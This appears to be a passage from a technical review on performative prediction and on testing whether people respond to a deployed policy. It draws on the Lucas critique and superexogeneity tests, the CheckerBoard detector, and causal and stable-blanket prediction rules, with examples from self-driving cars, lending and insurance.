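| 3 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 5.0% | 5.1% |

The model passes after every refit, but every deployment exceeds the limit. The excess shrinks only because each policy change is smaller than the last. In this example, the model's error in the stepping-out rate is always 0.6 times the change in the yielding rate, however many times the company has refitted. Lee and Zrnic prove more generally that retraining keeps the model near the current stable point if responses are weak enough and outside drift is slow. Their result does not help a company that wants to make a large change.

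A company that moves slowly can therefore build up a misleading record. Suppose it raises its yielding rate from 0.20 to 0.40 in steps of 0.05 and refits the model each time. The model's stepping-out rate is off by only three points at each step, and the model passes again after every refit. The company then deploys the car that yields 90 per cent of the time. The latest model has a stepping-out rate of 0.34 and predicts danger in 3.4 per cent of encounters, but the true figure is 6.4 per cent.

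In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study refitting a simulator when the change comes from outside. A store that keeps its old orders and sells out can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand changes only for orders that the store never places, refitting the simulator to the store's own data never reveals the change. Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss, compared with the best fixed policy, then grows with the square of the store's operating time. They suggest trying other actions at random on a sample of units for a limited period.

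That remedy works for the store because its data is missing an action. The crossing log is missing people who have got used to the other policy, and a few randomly chosen cars would not get people used to it.

### Making the policy an input

The company with the gradual rollout discarded its earlier data at each refit. Its five models had stepping-out rates of 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.31 and 0.34, which lie on a straight line when plotted against the yielding rate. If it had kept all the data and fitted *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *π*), with the policy as an additional input, it could have extended the line to a yielding rate of 0.9 and predicted a stepping-out rate of 0.64. This new mechanism is the same under every policy because it explicitly includes the policy's effect.

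Mendler-Dünner and colleagues explore a version of this repair that they call predicting from predictions. The analyst records what the deployed model predicted about each person and uses that prediction, along with the person's features, to predict the outcome. Recording the predictions is necessary, but it isn't always enough. Suppose a bank's model predicts 2*x* for a person with feature *x*, and the outcomes are also 2*x* on average. The feature may have caused all of this, the prediction may have caused all of it, or each may have contributed half. If the bank switches to a model that predicts *x*, the average outcomes under these three explanations would be 2*x*, *x* and 1.5*x*, respectively. The old data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the prediction was always exactly twice the feature.

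Mendler-Dünner and colleagues find three conditions under which the two effects can be separated. The bank may have added some randomness to its predictions. It may sort predictions into a few bands, so that nearly identical people on either side of a boundary get different predictions. Or the deployed model may be more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes, so its peculiarities affect outcomes only through the predictions.

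All of this depends on the model affecting a person only through its prediction about that person. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe predictions as a natural mediator in many economic settings, where two models that make the same predictions have the same effect. Under the narrower assumption that each person's outcome depends only on their own prediction, a bank with a million customers has a million observations of how predictions affect outcomes. Pedestrians who rely on reputation respond to the policy as a whole, so the company gets only one observation of how *π* affects them for each distinct policy it deploys.

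Suppose the stepping-out rate also varies between deployments for unrelated reasons, such as weather, with a standard deviation of three points. Even if the company knows that the relation is a straight line, its five deployments between 0.20 and 0.40 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.86 for the rate at 0.9. The company then expects danger in somewhere between 4 and 9 per cent of encounters. Increasing the number of encounters recorded in each deployment from 10,000 to a million would narrow the interval by only about 1 per cent. Spreading the five deployments between 0.20 and 0.80 would narrow it to about a quarter of its width, but the company would have to deploy policies it has little reason to trust.

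Real policies also differ in more than one feature. A car can brake earlier, leave a larger gap or creep forward at a crossing. If pedestrians respond linearly to ten such features, the company needs at least eleven deployments to estimate the effects. Each deployment has to last long enough for people to react. At the same pace of adjustment as before, 90 per cent of the change takes eight months, so five deployments take more than three years. The company can save time by using different cities as separate deployments, if reputations do not spread between them and it can account for other differences between them.

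Research on performative prediction has begun to count deployments and samples separately. *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (2023) assumes that the learner does not know the distribution map and has to discover it by deploying one model per step and collecting many samples from each. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for procedures that need few deployments, but it aims at performative stability, which does not require knowing how people would respond to policies far from the stable one.

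### What a rejection establishes

When an invariance test rejects, the company learns that the mechanism differed between at least two of the environments it compared, subject to the test's error rate. If the log contained one model's predictions, the company learns that this model is wrong somewhere under the policy in use. The test doesn't show whether a response, a school or an unrecorded variable caused the difference.

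When an invariance test rejects, the agent may still have no reason to act differently. In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023) construct an example in which the environment raises or lowers everyone's outcome by the same amount, whether or not they receive a treatment. The test of full invariance rejects (*p* = 0.01), but a test of whether the treatment's *effect* is the same in both environments does not (*p* = 0.64). In the simulated equations, the effect is exactly the same. Since the best treatment for each person depends only on the effect, a doctor could go on treating patients as before.

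*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, by Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), shows that observational data alone, however much there is, can never certify that a simulator correctly predicts how a real process will react to different actions. This is because nobody observes what would have happened under the actions not taken. The data can still prove a simulator wrong. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the lowest possible average under an action comes from assuming that every case without that action would have had an outcome of 0, and the highest from assuming 1. A simulator whose predicted average falls outside these bounds is wrong, even if hidden variables influenced who received which action. Cornish and colleagues used these bounds to test a simulator of human physiology against records of intensive-care patients with sepsis.

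These bounds allow for any hidden variable, but they assume that a policy affects each case's outcome only through the actions taken in that case. Suppose the company's cars now yield 80 per cent of the time, and pedestrians, who go by the cars' reputation, step out in 58 per cent of encounters. The bounds on the stepping-out rate when a car yields are 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.464 and 0.464 + 0.2 = 0.664. If the cars start yielding every time, the rate will rise to 0.70. A simulator's correct prediction of 0.70 for cars that always yield is outside the bounds, so with enough of today's data the test would reject the simulator.

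## How well tests have detected responses in practice

Macroeconomists have tested for half a century whether people respond to policy, mostly that of central banks. A central bank's deployed policy is its rule for setting interest rates, and the world model is a set of equations, fitted to past data, that forecasts inflation and output. Central banks occasionally change their rules, so economists can check whether the fitted equations still hold afterward.

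### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that they would not survive. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, write the kind of model he criticised as

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *Θ*, noise),

where *y* describes the economy, *x* includes the central bank's actions and *Θ* contains the fitted coefficients. Analysts compared policies by putting different values of *x* into the model and leaving *Θ* alone. But people make decisions partly by forecasting what the central bank will do, so *Θ* may depend on the parameters *λ* of the bank's own rule. The model then needs *Θ*(*λ*) where it has *Θ*, just as a world model may need *P_π* where it has *P*.

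Suppose that 70 per cent of excess inflation remains a year later under a lax central bank, and 30 per cent under a strict one. If inflation is 4 points too high, unions that understand the bank will expect 2.8 points of excess next year under the lax bank and 1.2 under the strict one, and will set their wage demands accordingly. A model fitted to the lax years will still predict wage demands based on 2.8 points after the strict bank takes over.

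Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Estrella and Fuhrer treat this as a hypothesis about the size of an effect, one that data can contradict. The fitted equations could stay accurate because the policy changes were small, or because people forecast inflation from past inflation whatever the central bank does.

### Superexogeneity

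Economists call a variable superexogenous for a relation if the relation stays constant when the process that generates the variable changes. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, add that this can hold only for a stated class of changes, since no relation stays constant under every possible change.

To see what the condition requires, let *z* be the policy action, *m* its expected value under the current policy, and *y* people's behaviour. Suppose people respond to the expected action with strength *β* and to any surprise with strength *γ*:

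*y* = *a* + *βm* + *γ*(*z* − *m*) + noise = *a* + *γz* + (*β* − *γ*)*m* + noise.

Regressing *y* on *z* alone gives the slope *γ* and the intercept *a* + (*β* − *γ*)*m*. If *β* = *γ*, the intercept does not depend on the expected action *m*, and the regression is the same under every policy. Otherwise the intercept changes whenever the policy's expected action changes.

Both kinds of pedestrian at the crossing fit this formula, with *z* equal to 1 when the car yields and *m* equal to the yielding rate. For pedestrians who watch the car, *β* and *γ* are both 0.6, so the regression is the same at any yielding rate. For those who go by reputation, *β* is 0.6 and *γ* is 0, so the intercept is 0.1 + 0.6*m* and changes whenever the company changes the yielding rate.

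Robert Engle and David Hendry set out four conditions for superexogeneity in 1993: *γ* is constant over time, *β* equals *γ*, the relation's parameters do not change when the policy process does, and the variance of the noise is constant. Nobody observes *m*, so in their test the analyst first models how the policy variable behaves over time, including periods when its average or variance shifted, and then adds the estimated averages and variances to the regression of *y* on *z*. If they help to explain *y* even with *z* included, people are responding to the policy as well as to the action.

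A simpler version tests two equations for stability, one for the central bank's behaviour and one for everybody else's. If the first equation broke at some date and the second did not, the analyst concludes that the second does not depend on the first. Both versions require that the policy changed during the sample, and both treat a failure to find a break as evidence that there was none.

### Many studies and few violations

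Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also describe many studies whose superexogeneity tests counted against it. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) pooled the published results statistically and found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted models with questionable specifications.

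Hendry and Santos tested the much-studied case of British demand for money, using about a hundred quarters of data ending in 1989, a period with two oil crises, a new sales tax and large swings in interest rates. They found ten sudden shifts in spending, inflation and interest rates, then tested whether those ten dates also mattered for how much money people held. The result was not significant (*F* = 1.28). With a looser threshold they found 37 shifts, and the result was just significant at the 5 per cent level. They conclude that there is minimal evidence against superexogeneity here.

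Estrella and Fuhrer compared several models on American data from 1966 to 1997. One forecast inflation and output from their own past values, the approach Lucas had warned against. The others explicitly included people's expectations of the future, the approach economists developed in response. They split the data at the third quarter of 1979, when Paul Volcker had just taken over the Federal Reserve and changed how it operated. The backward-looking model showed no significant break (*p* = 0.35). The simple forward-looking model did (*p* below 10⁻¹⁴), as did a version with more flexible errors (*p* = 0.0015).

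When Estrella and Fuhrer let the test search for the date of the break, it rejected stability even for the backward-looking model (*p* = 0.019), though far less strongly than for the forward-looking models. They warn that a model that was stable through past policy changes may still fail under future ones.

Their results for the Federal Reserve's own behaviour suggest caution about every non-rejection in their work. The change in that behaviour is about as well documented as a policy change can be. An interest-rate equation fitted to data up to 1979 had typical errors of 0.77 points before that date and 1.85 afterwards. Yet formal tests for a break in the equation at 1979 gave *p*-values between 0.046 and 0.263, depending on the test and the exact form of the equation. Tests that barely detect the policy change are unlikely to detect its weaker, indirect effect on everyone else.

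### Simulated economies in which the critique is true

Running a test on data where the answer is known can show how informative a pass is. Lindé (2001) did this in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, using a business cycle model in which the critique mattered quantitatively. The superexogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. Hendry and Santos report that Psaradakis and Sola (1996), in *On the power of tests for superexogeneity and structural invariance*, had also found such tests to have relatively low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real violation.

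In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) quantified the problem by simulating an economy in which households and firms look ahead, and changing only the central bank's rule. In the long run, the bank raises interest rates by 0.4 points for each point of inflation under the first rule and by 1.5 points under the second. The first response is too weak to pin down people's expectations, so inflation is more volatile and more persistent under that rule. They simulated 82 quarters under the first rule and 61 under the second, to match the American data economists typically use.

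Lubik and Surico fitted the usual backward-looking equations to each of 20,000 histories and ran a Chow test, which compares the fit of one set of coefficients for the whole sample with the fit of separate sets before and after the policy change. They simulated economies without a policy change to set a threshold that gave false positives 5 per cent of the time. They then repeated the exercise with 150 quarters under each rule.

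| Equation | Chow test, 82 and 61 quarters | Corrected test, 82 and 61 quarters | Chow test, 150 quarters each | Corrected test, 150 quarters each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% | 3% | 12% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 19% | 78% |
| Interest rate | 91% | 94% | 99% | 99% |

The Chow test nearly always detected the change in the bank's rule. It detected the resulting change in the output equation less often than it would have given a false alarm in an economy where nothing had changed. An analyst who ran both tests would usually have concluded that the policy had changed but the economy's behaviour had not, the same pattern the empirical studies reported.

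The Chow test missed a large effect. The change of rule cut the standard deviation of inflation by 67 per cent and that of output by 42 per cent. This fall in volatility also caused the test to fail. A Chow test compares the difference between the two fits with the average size of the errors, assuming that errors are equally large in both periods. But the typical error in the inflation equation was 1.55 before the change and 0.65 after it. The larger errors of the first period dominate the average, so a difference that is large relative to the second period's errors looks small. The corrected test in the table rescales each period by its own error size.

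More data made it easier to detect the change in the inflation equation but not the change in the output equation. Lubik and Surico suggest that the policy change may have altered the output equation too little for any test to detect, since technology shocks drive most movements in output in models of this type. They also tried a smaller policy change, from a response of 1.5 to one of 2.5, both of which pin down expectations. The Chow test then detected the change in the inflation equation 10 per cent of the time, and the corrected test 23 per cent. Even the change in the bank's own rule went undetected in about half of the histories.

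At these rates, a single non-rejection should change an economist's mind very little. Suppose an economist thinks it as likely as not that the inflation equation depends on policy. The Chow test fails to reject 91 per cent of the time if the equation does depend on policy, and 95 per cent of the time if it doesn't. One non-rejection should therefore lower the economist's probability from 50 to 49 per cent. Twenty independent non-rejections would lower it to 30 per cent, but studies of the same few policy changes are not independent. With the corrected test, one non-rejection would lower it to 37 per cent. So a survey like Ericsson and Irons's does count against the critique, but how much depends almost entirely on the power of the tests it covers.

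Lubik and Surico's detection rates come from one model economy, and they say that the results depend on the model. But their correction also changes the result on real data. For American data from 1960 to 2005, the Chow test found no break in the output or inflation equation at any date, while their corrected test, which allows for changing error sizes, found breaks in all three equations, with estimated dates of 1980 for the interest rate, 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output.

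Those dates fit a response to the Federal Reserve, but they also fit smaller economic shocks from the early 1980s on. Economists call these explanations "good policy" and "good luck", and choosing between them is the same problem as with the courteous car and the new school. Lubik and Surico simulated both explanations. Either can reproduce the fall in volatility, but only the change in the Fed's policy rule reproduces the fall in the persistence of inflation, from 0.69 to 0.29 on their measure. With smaller shocks alone, persistence is about 0.3 both before and after. This is a good argument for a response if the simulated economy is roughly right, but it needs a structural model, which the stability tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

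### Changes that leave the average alone

*Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) suggests a different reason why tests miss so much, which is that changes are hard to detect when they leave long-run averages the same. In its simulation, two variables each depend on both variables' previous values, and three of the four coefficients change sign halfway through 120 observations without changing the long-run averages. Over 1,000 runs, the test's detection rate never reached 25 per cent. An analyst who fitted a single model to the whole sample would have got the wrong sign for some effects of a policy intervention.

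Hendry and Santos found that a Chow test's ability to detect a change depended largely on whether the change moved the long-run averages. They simulated 100 observations and changed every coefficient for the last 25, by amounts far larger than real economies are likely to produce, but kept the long-run averages the same. The test detected this less than 13 per cent of the time. When they instead kept the coefficients the same and moved only the constants, by five standard deviations of the noise, the averages moved too, and the test detected the change almost every time, even when it lasted for a single period.

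Estrella and Fuhrer's results show the same distinction. The simple forward-looking model had failed badly, and they found that the whole rejection came from a shift in its constants. When the constants were free to change, the test detected no instability in the remaining coefficients, partly because the model fitted so poorly that there was little to compare.

At a crossing, pedestrians might respond by stepping out more often in front of slow cars and less often in front of fast ones, or the reverse, while the overall stepping-out rate stayed at 22 per cent. Tests miss this kind of response. The two changes would have very different consequences for safety, but a monitor that tracks the overall rate would detect neither.

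Hendry and Santos built their automatic test around shifts in the average, which can feasibly be detected. It searches the policy variable's history for unusual dates, then checks whether those dates matter in the behavioural equation. In the simulations below, people respond to expected policy with strength 1, but the fitted slope is 2, so the equation is badly wrong as a guide to policy. The test's nominal false-alarm rate is 2.5 per cent.

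| Shift in average policy (standard deviations) | Date unknown, 100 observations | Date unknown, 300 observations | Date known, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 6.5% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 61.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 71.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |

Tests are much more likely to detect a small shift when its date is known. A company that deploys a new policy knows the date, which gives it a large advantage over an economist searching through decades of data. The advantage shrinks when the equation is only slightly wrong. If people respond to expected policy with strength 1.75, the test misses a shift of four standard deviations on a known date in more than half of the simulations. Knowing the date also doesn't rule out other causes, such as a school that opened in the same month.

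### Reasons to expect little response

Tests with low power might miss a response, but Hendry thinks that in many cases there was none to miss. Lucas assumed that people work out how the economy behaves under each policy and adjust their decision rules to it. Hendry objects that economies change in ways nobody can anticipate, so sensible people use forecasting rules that cope with surprises, such as expecting prices to rise next quarter by as much as they rose this quarter. When a new policy changes inflation, these people change their forecasts without needing to change the rule, so an equation that contains last quarter's inflation remains correct.

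Pedestrians who just watch whether the approaching car slows down are using a rule of this type. The argument is weaker for people with a lot at stake and good information, such as the Kenyan participants who saw the weights of the rule that paid them. Hendry also accepts that undetected changes could be dangerous for policy models. He expects most policy changes to move averages, so the errors show up quickly, but he calls this "cold comfort" for the policymaker and for people living with the wrong policy.

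A second reason is the size of the policy change. Leeper and Zha (2003) model an economy in which policy switches between regimes and people infer the current regime from what they observe. Forecasts from a fitted linear model stay reliable as long as an intervention does not noticeably change people's beliefs about the regime. Economists call such interventions modest.

If a pedestrian meets 20 self-driving cars that yield 20 per cent of the time, about 4 will yield, give or take 2. If the cars yielded 25 per cent of the time, about 5 would yield, a difference the pedestrian could not tell from chance. With the courteous car, about 18 would yield. The company could reasonably use its old stepping-out rate to plan for the change to 25 per cent, but not for the change to the courteous car.

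Modest changes to a policy may add up to one that other agents notice. Pedestrians, for example, might miss each small step but notice after a year that cars have become much more polite. An announcement can make people notice a change immediately. Harrison (2014) applied the Leeper–Zha criterion to forward guidance, in which a central bank announces the likely path of its interest rate, and treated the estimated effects as reliable only if the announcement was unlikely to change what people believed about how the bank makes policy.

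Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) still use this argument in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, which studies how a central bank should choose a path for its interest rate from estimated responses. In one of their two settings, the bank sets the rate each quarter while the private sector keeps expecting the old rule, so every departure from that rule is a surprise. They consider this assumption sensible for modest interventions over short horizons. In their application, a policymaker at the start of 2006 chooses a path for the next eight quarters, and the recommended path is well above the actual one. Reaching it takes large surprises in several consecutive quarters, which they note makes it less credible that people would keep being surprised.

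In their other setting, the bank announces the interest-rate path in advance. This builds on 2023 work by McKay and Wolf and by Barnichon and Mesters, whose method for calculating the effects of a new rule withstands the Lucas critique for a large class of linear models. The method assumes that the rule affects people's behavior only through the path of interest rates it leads them to expect. A researcher who has measured how people reacted to several distinct kinds of policy news can combine those reactions to imitate the new rule. Kitagawa and Martinalli have three such kinds of news, so they can control the expected path only at some horizons.

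The same data lead to different policy recommendations depending on what each setting assumes people know about the policy. With repeated surprises, the recommended policy for 2006 is substantially tighter than what the Federal Reserve did. With an announcement, the version that accounts for uncertainty in the estimates recommends a moderate tightening followed by easing.

### A test that changes the rule on purpose

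Economists usually have one or two policy changes to study and no control over when they happened. A company that makes thousands of automated decisions a day can change its rule a hundred times on a schedule it chooses. It can sometimes estimate the strength of the feedback from the different rules that routine retraining produces, but a planned schedule makes it much easier to separate the response from outside events.

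The CheckerBoard detector of Gower-Winter and colleagues, which swaps predictions on such a schedule, works in three stages. It first divides the range of a feature into regions and gives every case in a region the same prediction until the next swap. The number of cases between swaps is the trial length. If a feature runs from −1 to 1 and each region has width 1, a lender using a trial length of 1,000 would approve every applicant above zero and reject every applicant below it for 1,000 applications, then do the opposite for the next 1,000.

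Next, the detector compares the first 100 and last 100 cases of each trial. If people who get the decision they want attract others like them, such cases should become more common during the trial. For each predicted class, the detector records two density changes per trial, one for cases the pattern classified correctly and one for cases it classified incorrectly. Finally, a Mann–Whitney test checks whether the changes in one group tend to rank above those in the other across all trials.

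Gower-Winter and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, divided into 100 trials of 1,000, and repeated each setting 50 times. The cases come from clusters, and a cluster's weight determines how often it supplies the next case. Weights start between 0 and 1, and each time a case gets a favourable prediction, its cluster's weight changes by *σ*, the strength of the response. The table shows the share of the 50 repetitions in which the detector reported a response, for a loop in which favourable predictions make similar cases rarer and for one in which only one of the two classes responds.

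| Strength of response *σ* | Favourable predictions make cases rarer | Only one class responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The detector nearly always finds strong responses but cannot distinguish the weakest ones from no response. The first row also shows more false detections than expected. The Mann–Whitney test used a significance level of 1 per cent, so false detections should have occurred in about one repetition in a hundred. Across all the experiments, the rate ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but if the true rate were 1 per cent, even 5 false detections in 50 repetitions would happen only about once in 7,000 times.

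Part of the excess in false alarms may come from how the detector builds its two groups. The published pseudocode calculates the first number for each trial as the change in the proportion of cases that the pattern got right. If the second is the change in the proportion it got wrong, the two always add up to zero, which violates the Mann–Whitney test's assumption that the groups are independent. With such groups, the test's real false-alarm rate at a nominal 1 per cent is about 7 per cent. A user could avoid that assumption by choosing the pattern for each trial at random and comparing the result with what other random orders would have given.

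A company would not want the checkerboard detector to make all its decisions, so Gower-Winter and colleagues also sent a random share of cases to an ordinary model. Detection fell as the model's share grew, at a rate that depended on the model. When the model guessed at random, and so caused no consistent response, it could take up to 75 per cent of cases before detection dropped much. When the model applied a fixed threshold, detection dropped noticeably at 25 per cent. The fixed model pushes the population towards a state in which the mix of arriving cases no longer changes, and the detector then has little change left to measure. The detector therefore works best before the model has been in use for long, or when the detector makes most of the decisions.

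Outside changes caused few extra false detections, whether the clusters jumped to new positions or drifted slowly. However, sudden jumps hid real responses when they came more often than the swaps. Gower-Winter and colleagues also point out that a group of cases that happened to drift from one region to the next within a trial would look like a response.

They compared the checkerboard detector with two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the features, detected the response to the threshold model at all but the weakest strength and did better than the checkerboard detector, but it would react the same way to changes that the model did not cause. DDM, which monitors the model's error rate, never detected a response. The simulated responses did not raise the error rate, and sometimes lowered it, because they brought in more of the cases that the model already got right.

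Gower-Winter and colleagues also inserted simulated responses into real records. In data about loans and drinking water, the detector found all but the weakest responses nearly every time. In credit-card transactions, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent, it found no responses of any strength. People adapt to classifiers most obviously in settings such as fraud, where the rare class is the one that matters.

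The test also requires making wrong decisions deliberately. In the earlier lending example, a checkerboard pattern that alternately lends to everyone above 0.5 and everyone below it would average 250 defaults per 1,000 applicants, compared with 80 under the original cutoff before anyone responded. In every trial it would also refuse many people who would have repaid. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that another method is needed where deliberate errors are infeasible or unethical.

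Time may limit these tests more than money. A lender with 10,000 applications a month could complete a trial of 1,000 in about three days, but applicants need far longer to adjust to a new score. If each trial had to last six months, the 100 trials used in the simulations would take 50 years. The Mann–Whitney test needs at least five values in each group to reach the 1 per cent level, even if the groups do not overlap, so the shortest possible experiment would take two and a half years.

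## What can stay invariant when agents respond

Testing for a response can take years, and it covers only the policies a company has already tried. A company can instead look for relations that responses cannot change and base its predictions only on those. People who respond to a rule usually change some things but not others. A borrower who pays to be added to a stranger's credit card account changes their credit file, but their income affects their ability to repay just as it did before. Invariance may therefore hold between some variables even when it fails between the ones a company tested.

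### Predicting from causes

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, turn this idea into a game. A leader publishes a prediction rule, and a follower then changes some of the variables the rule might use. In the game's causal model, one equation computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. The follower intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged, but cannot replace the outcome's equation. The leader knows which variables the follower can intervene on but may not know what the follower wants.

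Their example is an insurer that predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only the safety features affect them. Adding safety features lowers both the predicted and the true probability of a claim, whereas choosing a different colour lowers only the prediction. If drivers with red cars file more claims and some of them switch to grey for a lower premium, the claim rate for grey cars rises, just as bought credit history raised the default rate among people with clean files.

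An insurer avoids this problem by using only the direct causes of claims, called their causal parents. The equation for claims takes the safety features and some noise as inputs, and no follower can change it. So cars with, say, five safety features have the same claim rate whether drivers always had the features or installed them for the discount. If the noise is added to the effect of the causes, the rule's average squared error also stays the same whatever followers do.

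Horowitz and Rosenfeld distinguish two kinds of shift. If a rule uses only features like colour, responses change both the mix of features and the outcome rate for given features. If it uses only causes, responses change only the mix, which is a covariate shift. In their proof, the outcome is a function *h*(*x*, *u*) of the observed causes *x* and the hidden causes *u*. The probability of an outcome *y* at given *x* is then the total probability of all the *u* for which *h*(*x*, *u*) = *y*, which does not depend on the decision rule. This requires *x* and *u* to be independent, so that people who move to *x* have the same mix of hidden causes as those already there.

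A covariate shift can still cause errors, because people may move to values of *x* for which the insurer has little data. In one simulation by Kühne and colleagues, the error of a cause-only rule grew as followers gained freedom. The true relation had not changed, but the fitted rule was inaccurate where the followers moved. More training data reduced this error.

Using only causes also wastes information. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested several methods on card fraud records with simulated responses. An ordinary rule reached an accuracy of 66.7 per cent, and a rule that anticipated how people would change their features but assumed fixed outcomes reached 78.4. A method that used all the features and also estimated how changes in the causes would affect outcomes reached 87.8 per cent over ten rounds. A rule that used only causes also improved over the rounds, but much less. The best method was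 accurate partly because it induced 13.8 per cent of cases to change from a negative to a positive outcome. This left people worse off, as their average benefit minus cost fell from 0.25 under the ordinary rule to −0.65.

### The stable blanket

Some features that do not cause the outcome are still safe to use. Suppose an agency predicts which applicants for a benefit have a lung disease. Smoking causes the disease, and the disease affects both applicants' answers to a questionnaire and their scans. Applicants can exaggerate on the questionnaire but cannot alter the scan. A rule that used only causes would include smoking and ignore the scan, although the scan is more informative and just as hard to fake.

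Kühne and colleagues study a larger set of variables called the stable blanket. It contains the direct causes of the outcome, the direct effects that followers cannot influence, and any other direct causes of those effects. In the example, these are smoking, the scan and the type of scanner, which the agency needs to interpret the scan. The stable blanket excludes the questionnaire and anything that depends on it. Given the variables in the stable blanket, the outcome has the same distribution under every intervention the model allows.

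They prove that, for any fixed intervention, no rule that avoids the excluded variables has a lower expected error than the best rule that uses the stable blanket. The cause-only rule avoids those variables, so it cannot do better than the stable-blanket rule. Followers may choose a different intervention when the rule changes, but the comparison still holds if they want to maximize the leader's error, because the stable-blanket rule does at least as well under every intervention. It also holds if they want a high or a low prediction at little cost. Under each intervention, both rules' average prediction equals the true average outcome, so these followers rank the interventions the same way under either rule.

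For other followers, the cause-only rule can have a lower error than the stable-blanket rule. Kühne and colleagues construct a follower who wants the average squared prediction to be small. With this follower, the cause-only rule has an error of 0.222 and the stable-blanket rule has an error of 0.25.

One of their simulations uses linear equations, so the errors can be calculated exactly. The outcome has two causes and three effects. Followers can shift one cause and one effect by up to a fixed amount. A second effect depends on the effect they can shift, and they can't influence the third. The table gives the average squared error when followers want a low prediction and shift both variables down as far as they can.

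| Variables in the rule | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Stable blanket | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Everything | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.345 |

The rule that uses every variable is the most accurate until followers can shift the variables by about 0.45, so a leader who knows that responses will be small may do better by including the variables that followers can change. The stable blanket is the best choice against the worst possible intervention only if followers can do enough damage, for example by replacing the effects they control with pure noise. Kühne and colleagues also require that, in the causal graph, no effect outside the followers' direct reach depends on one they can change.

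Their counterexample shows why the condition on the graph matters. Suppose half of the applicants have the disease, and each applicant chooses between two laboratories. One never makes mistakes, and the other gets 10 per cent of results wrong. The stable blanket excludes the test result because it depends on the applicant's choice of laboratory. A rule that uses the stable blanket can do no better than predict 50 per cent for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25. A rule that uses the result can keep its error to at most 0.09, whichever laboratories applicants choose.

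Credit scoring illustrates the drawbacks of excluding a variable. Kühne and colleagues recount that Fair Isaac announced in 2007 that its next score would ignore authorized-user accounts, but after warnings that exclusion might violate Regulation B, it only reduced their weight. Exclusion would have made the score significantly less accurate for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own.

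### When responses remove the error

A cause-only rule normally makes mistakes because it does not account for hidden causes. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* proves that people's responses can sometimes eliminate these mistakes. Its main assumption, bounded ambiguity, is that hidden causes may decide the outcome for some people, but a limited improvement in the observed causes is enough to secure a good outcome whatever a person's hidden causes are.

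In a lending version of the paper's worked example, applicants' incomes are spread evenly on a scale from −1 to 1. Half of the applicants have family support, which the lender cannot see and which counts as 0.5 of extra income. Applicants repay if their income plus any support is at least zero. Everyone with an income above 0 therefore repays, everyone below −0.5 defaults, and those in between repay only if they have family support.

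Suppose the lender requires an income of at least 0, and applicants will spend up to 0.5 to get a loan, at a cost of 1 per unit of income. Everyone with an income between −0.5 and 0 then raises it to 0 and repays with or without support. Those below −0.5 keep their income as it is, and the lender correctly rejects them. The lender makes no mistakes, even if applicants are willing to spend more than it expected.

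A linear rule fitted to the old data would also use a feature such as education, which is correlated with family support but doesn't affect repayment. After people respond, that rule approves 87 per cent of applicants, and 16 per cent of all applicants get a loan and default. The cause-only rule approves 75 per cent, and nobody defaults. Applicants are better off on average with the cause-only rule if a default harms them by at least 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 that a loan is worth to them.

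If applicants spend at most a third instead of a half, the cause-only rule wrongly rejects about 4 per cent of them, but no linear rule does better. The proof for larger budgets also assumes that outcomes never get worse as the observed causes improve and that ambiguity is bounded. Bounded ambiguity is a strong assumption for loans, because illness or divorce can make people default at almost any income.

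Without bounded ambiguity, the same paper proves a weaker result. The loss of a cause-only rule trained on old data has an upper limit that depends on how uncertain the hidden cause and the outcome are. A rule that also uses correlated features has no such limit, because people can make those features arbitrarily misleading. In the simulations, the cause-only rule did much better when the correlated feature was easy to change, and slightly worse when the cause was easier to change. Some experiments took income and age from real credit records, but all used invented outcomes, so they illustrate the theorems without showing how often real loans or jobs satisfy the assumptions.

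### Cases in which the premise fails

These results assume that followers cannot change how the outcome arises from its causes, and Kühne and colleagues do not test this assumption. Suppose an insurer stops raising premiums after a driver's first claim. Drivers with five safety features may then take less care and claim more often, even though their recorded features have not changed. The insurer's rule has changed the equation for claims, so neither the causal parents nor the stable blanket gives a valid prediction.

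The pedestrians who rely on reputation are another such case, because the company's policy directly influences whether they step out. Only the joint dynamics, which take the pedestrian's action as an input, stay the same. For example, whether a car hits a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead depends on the car's speed and brakes, not on its maker's reputation.

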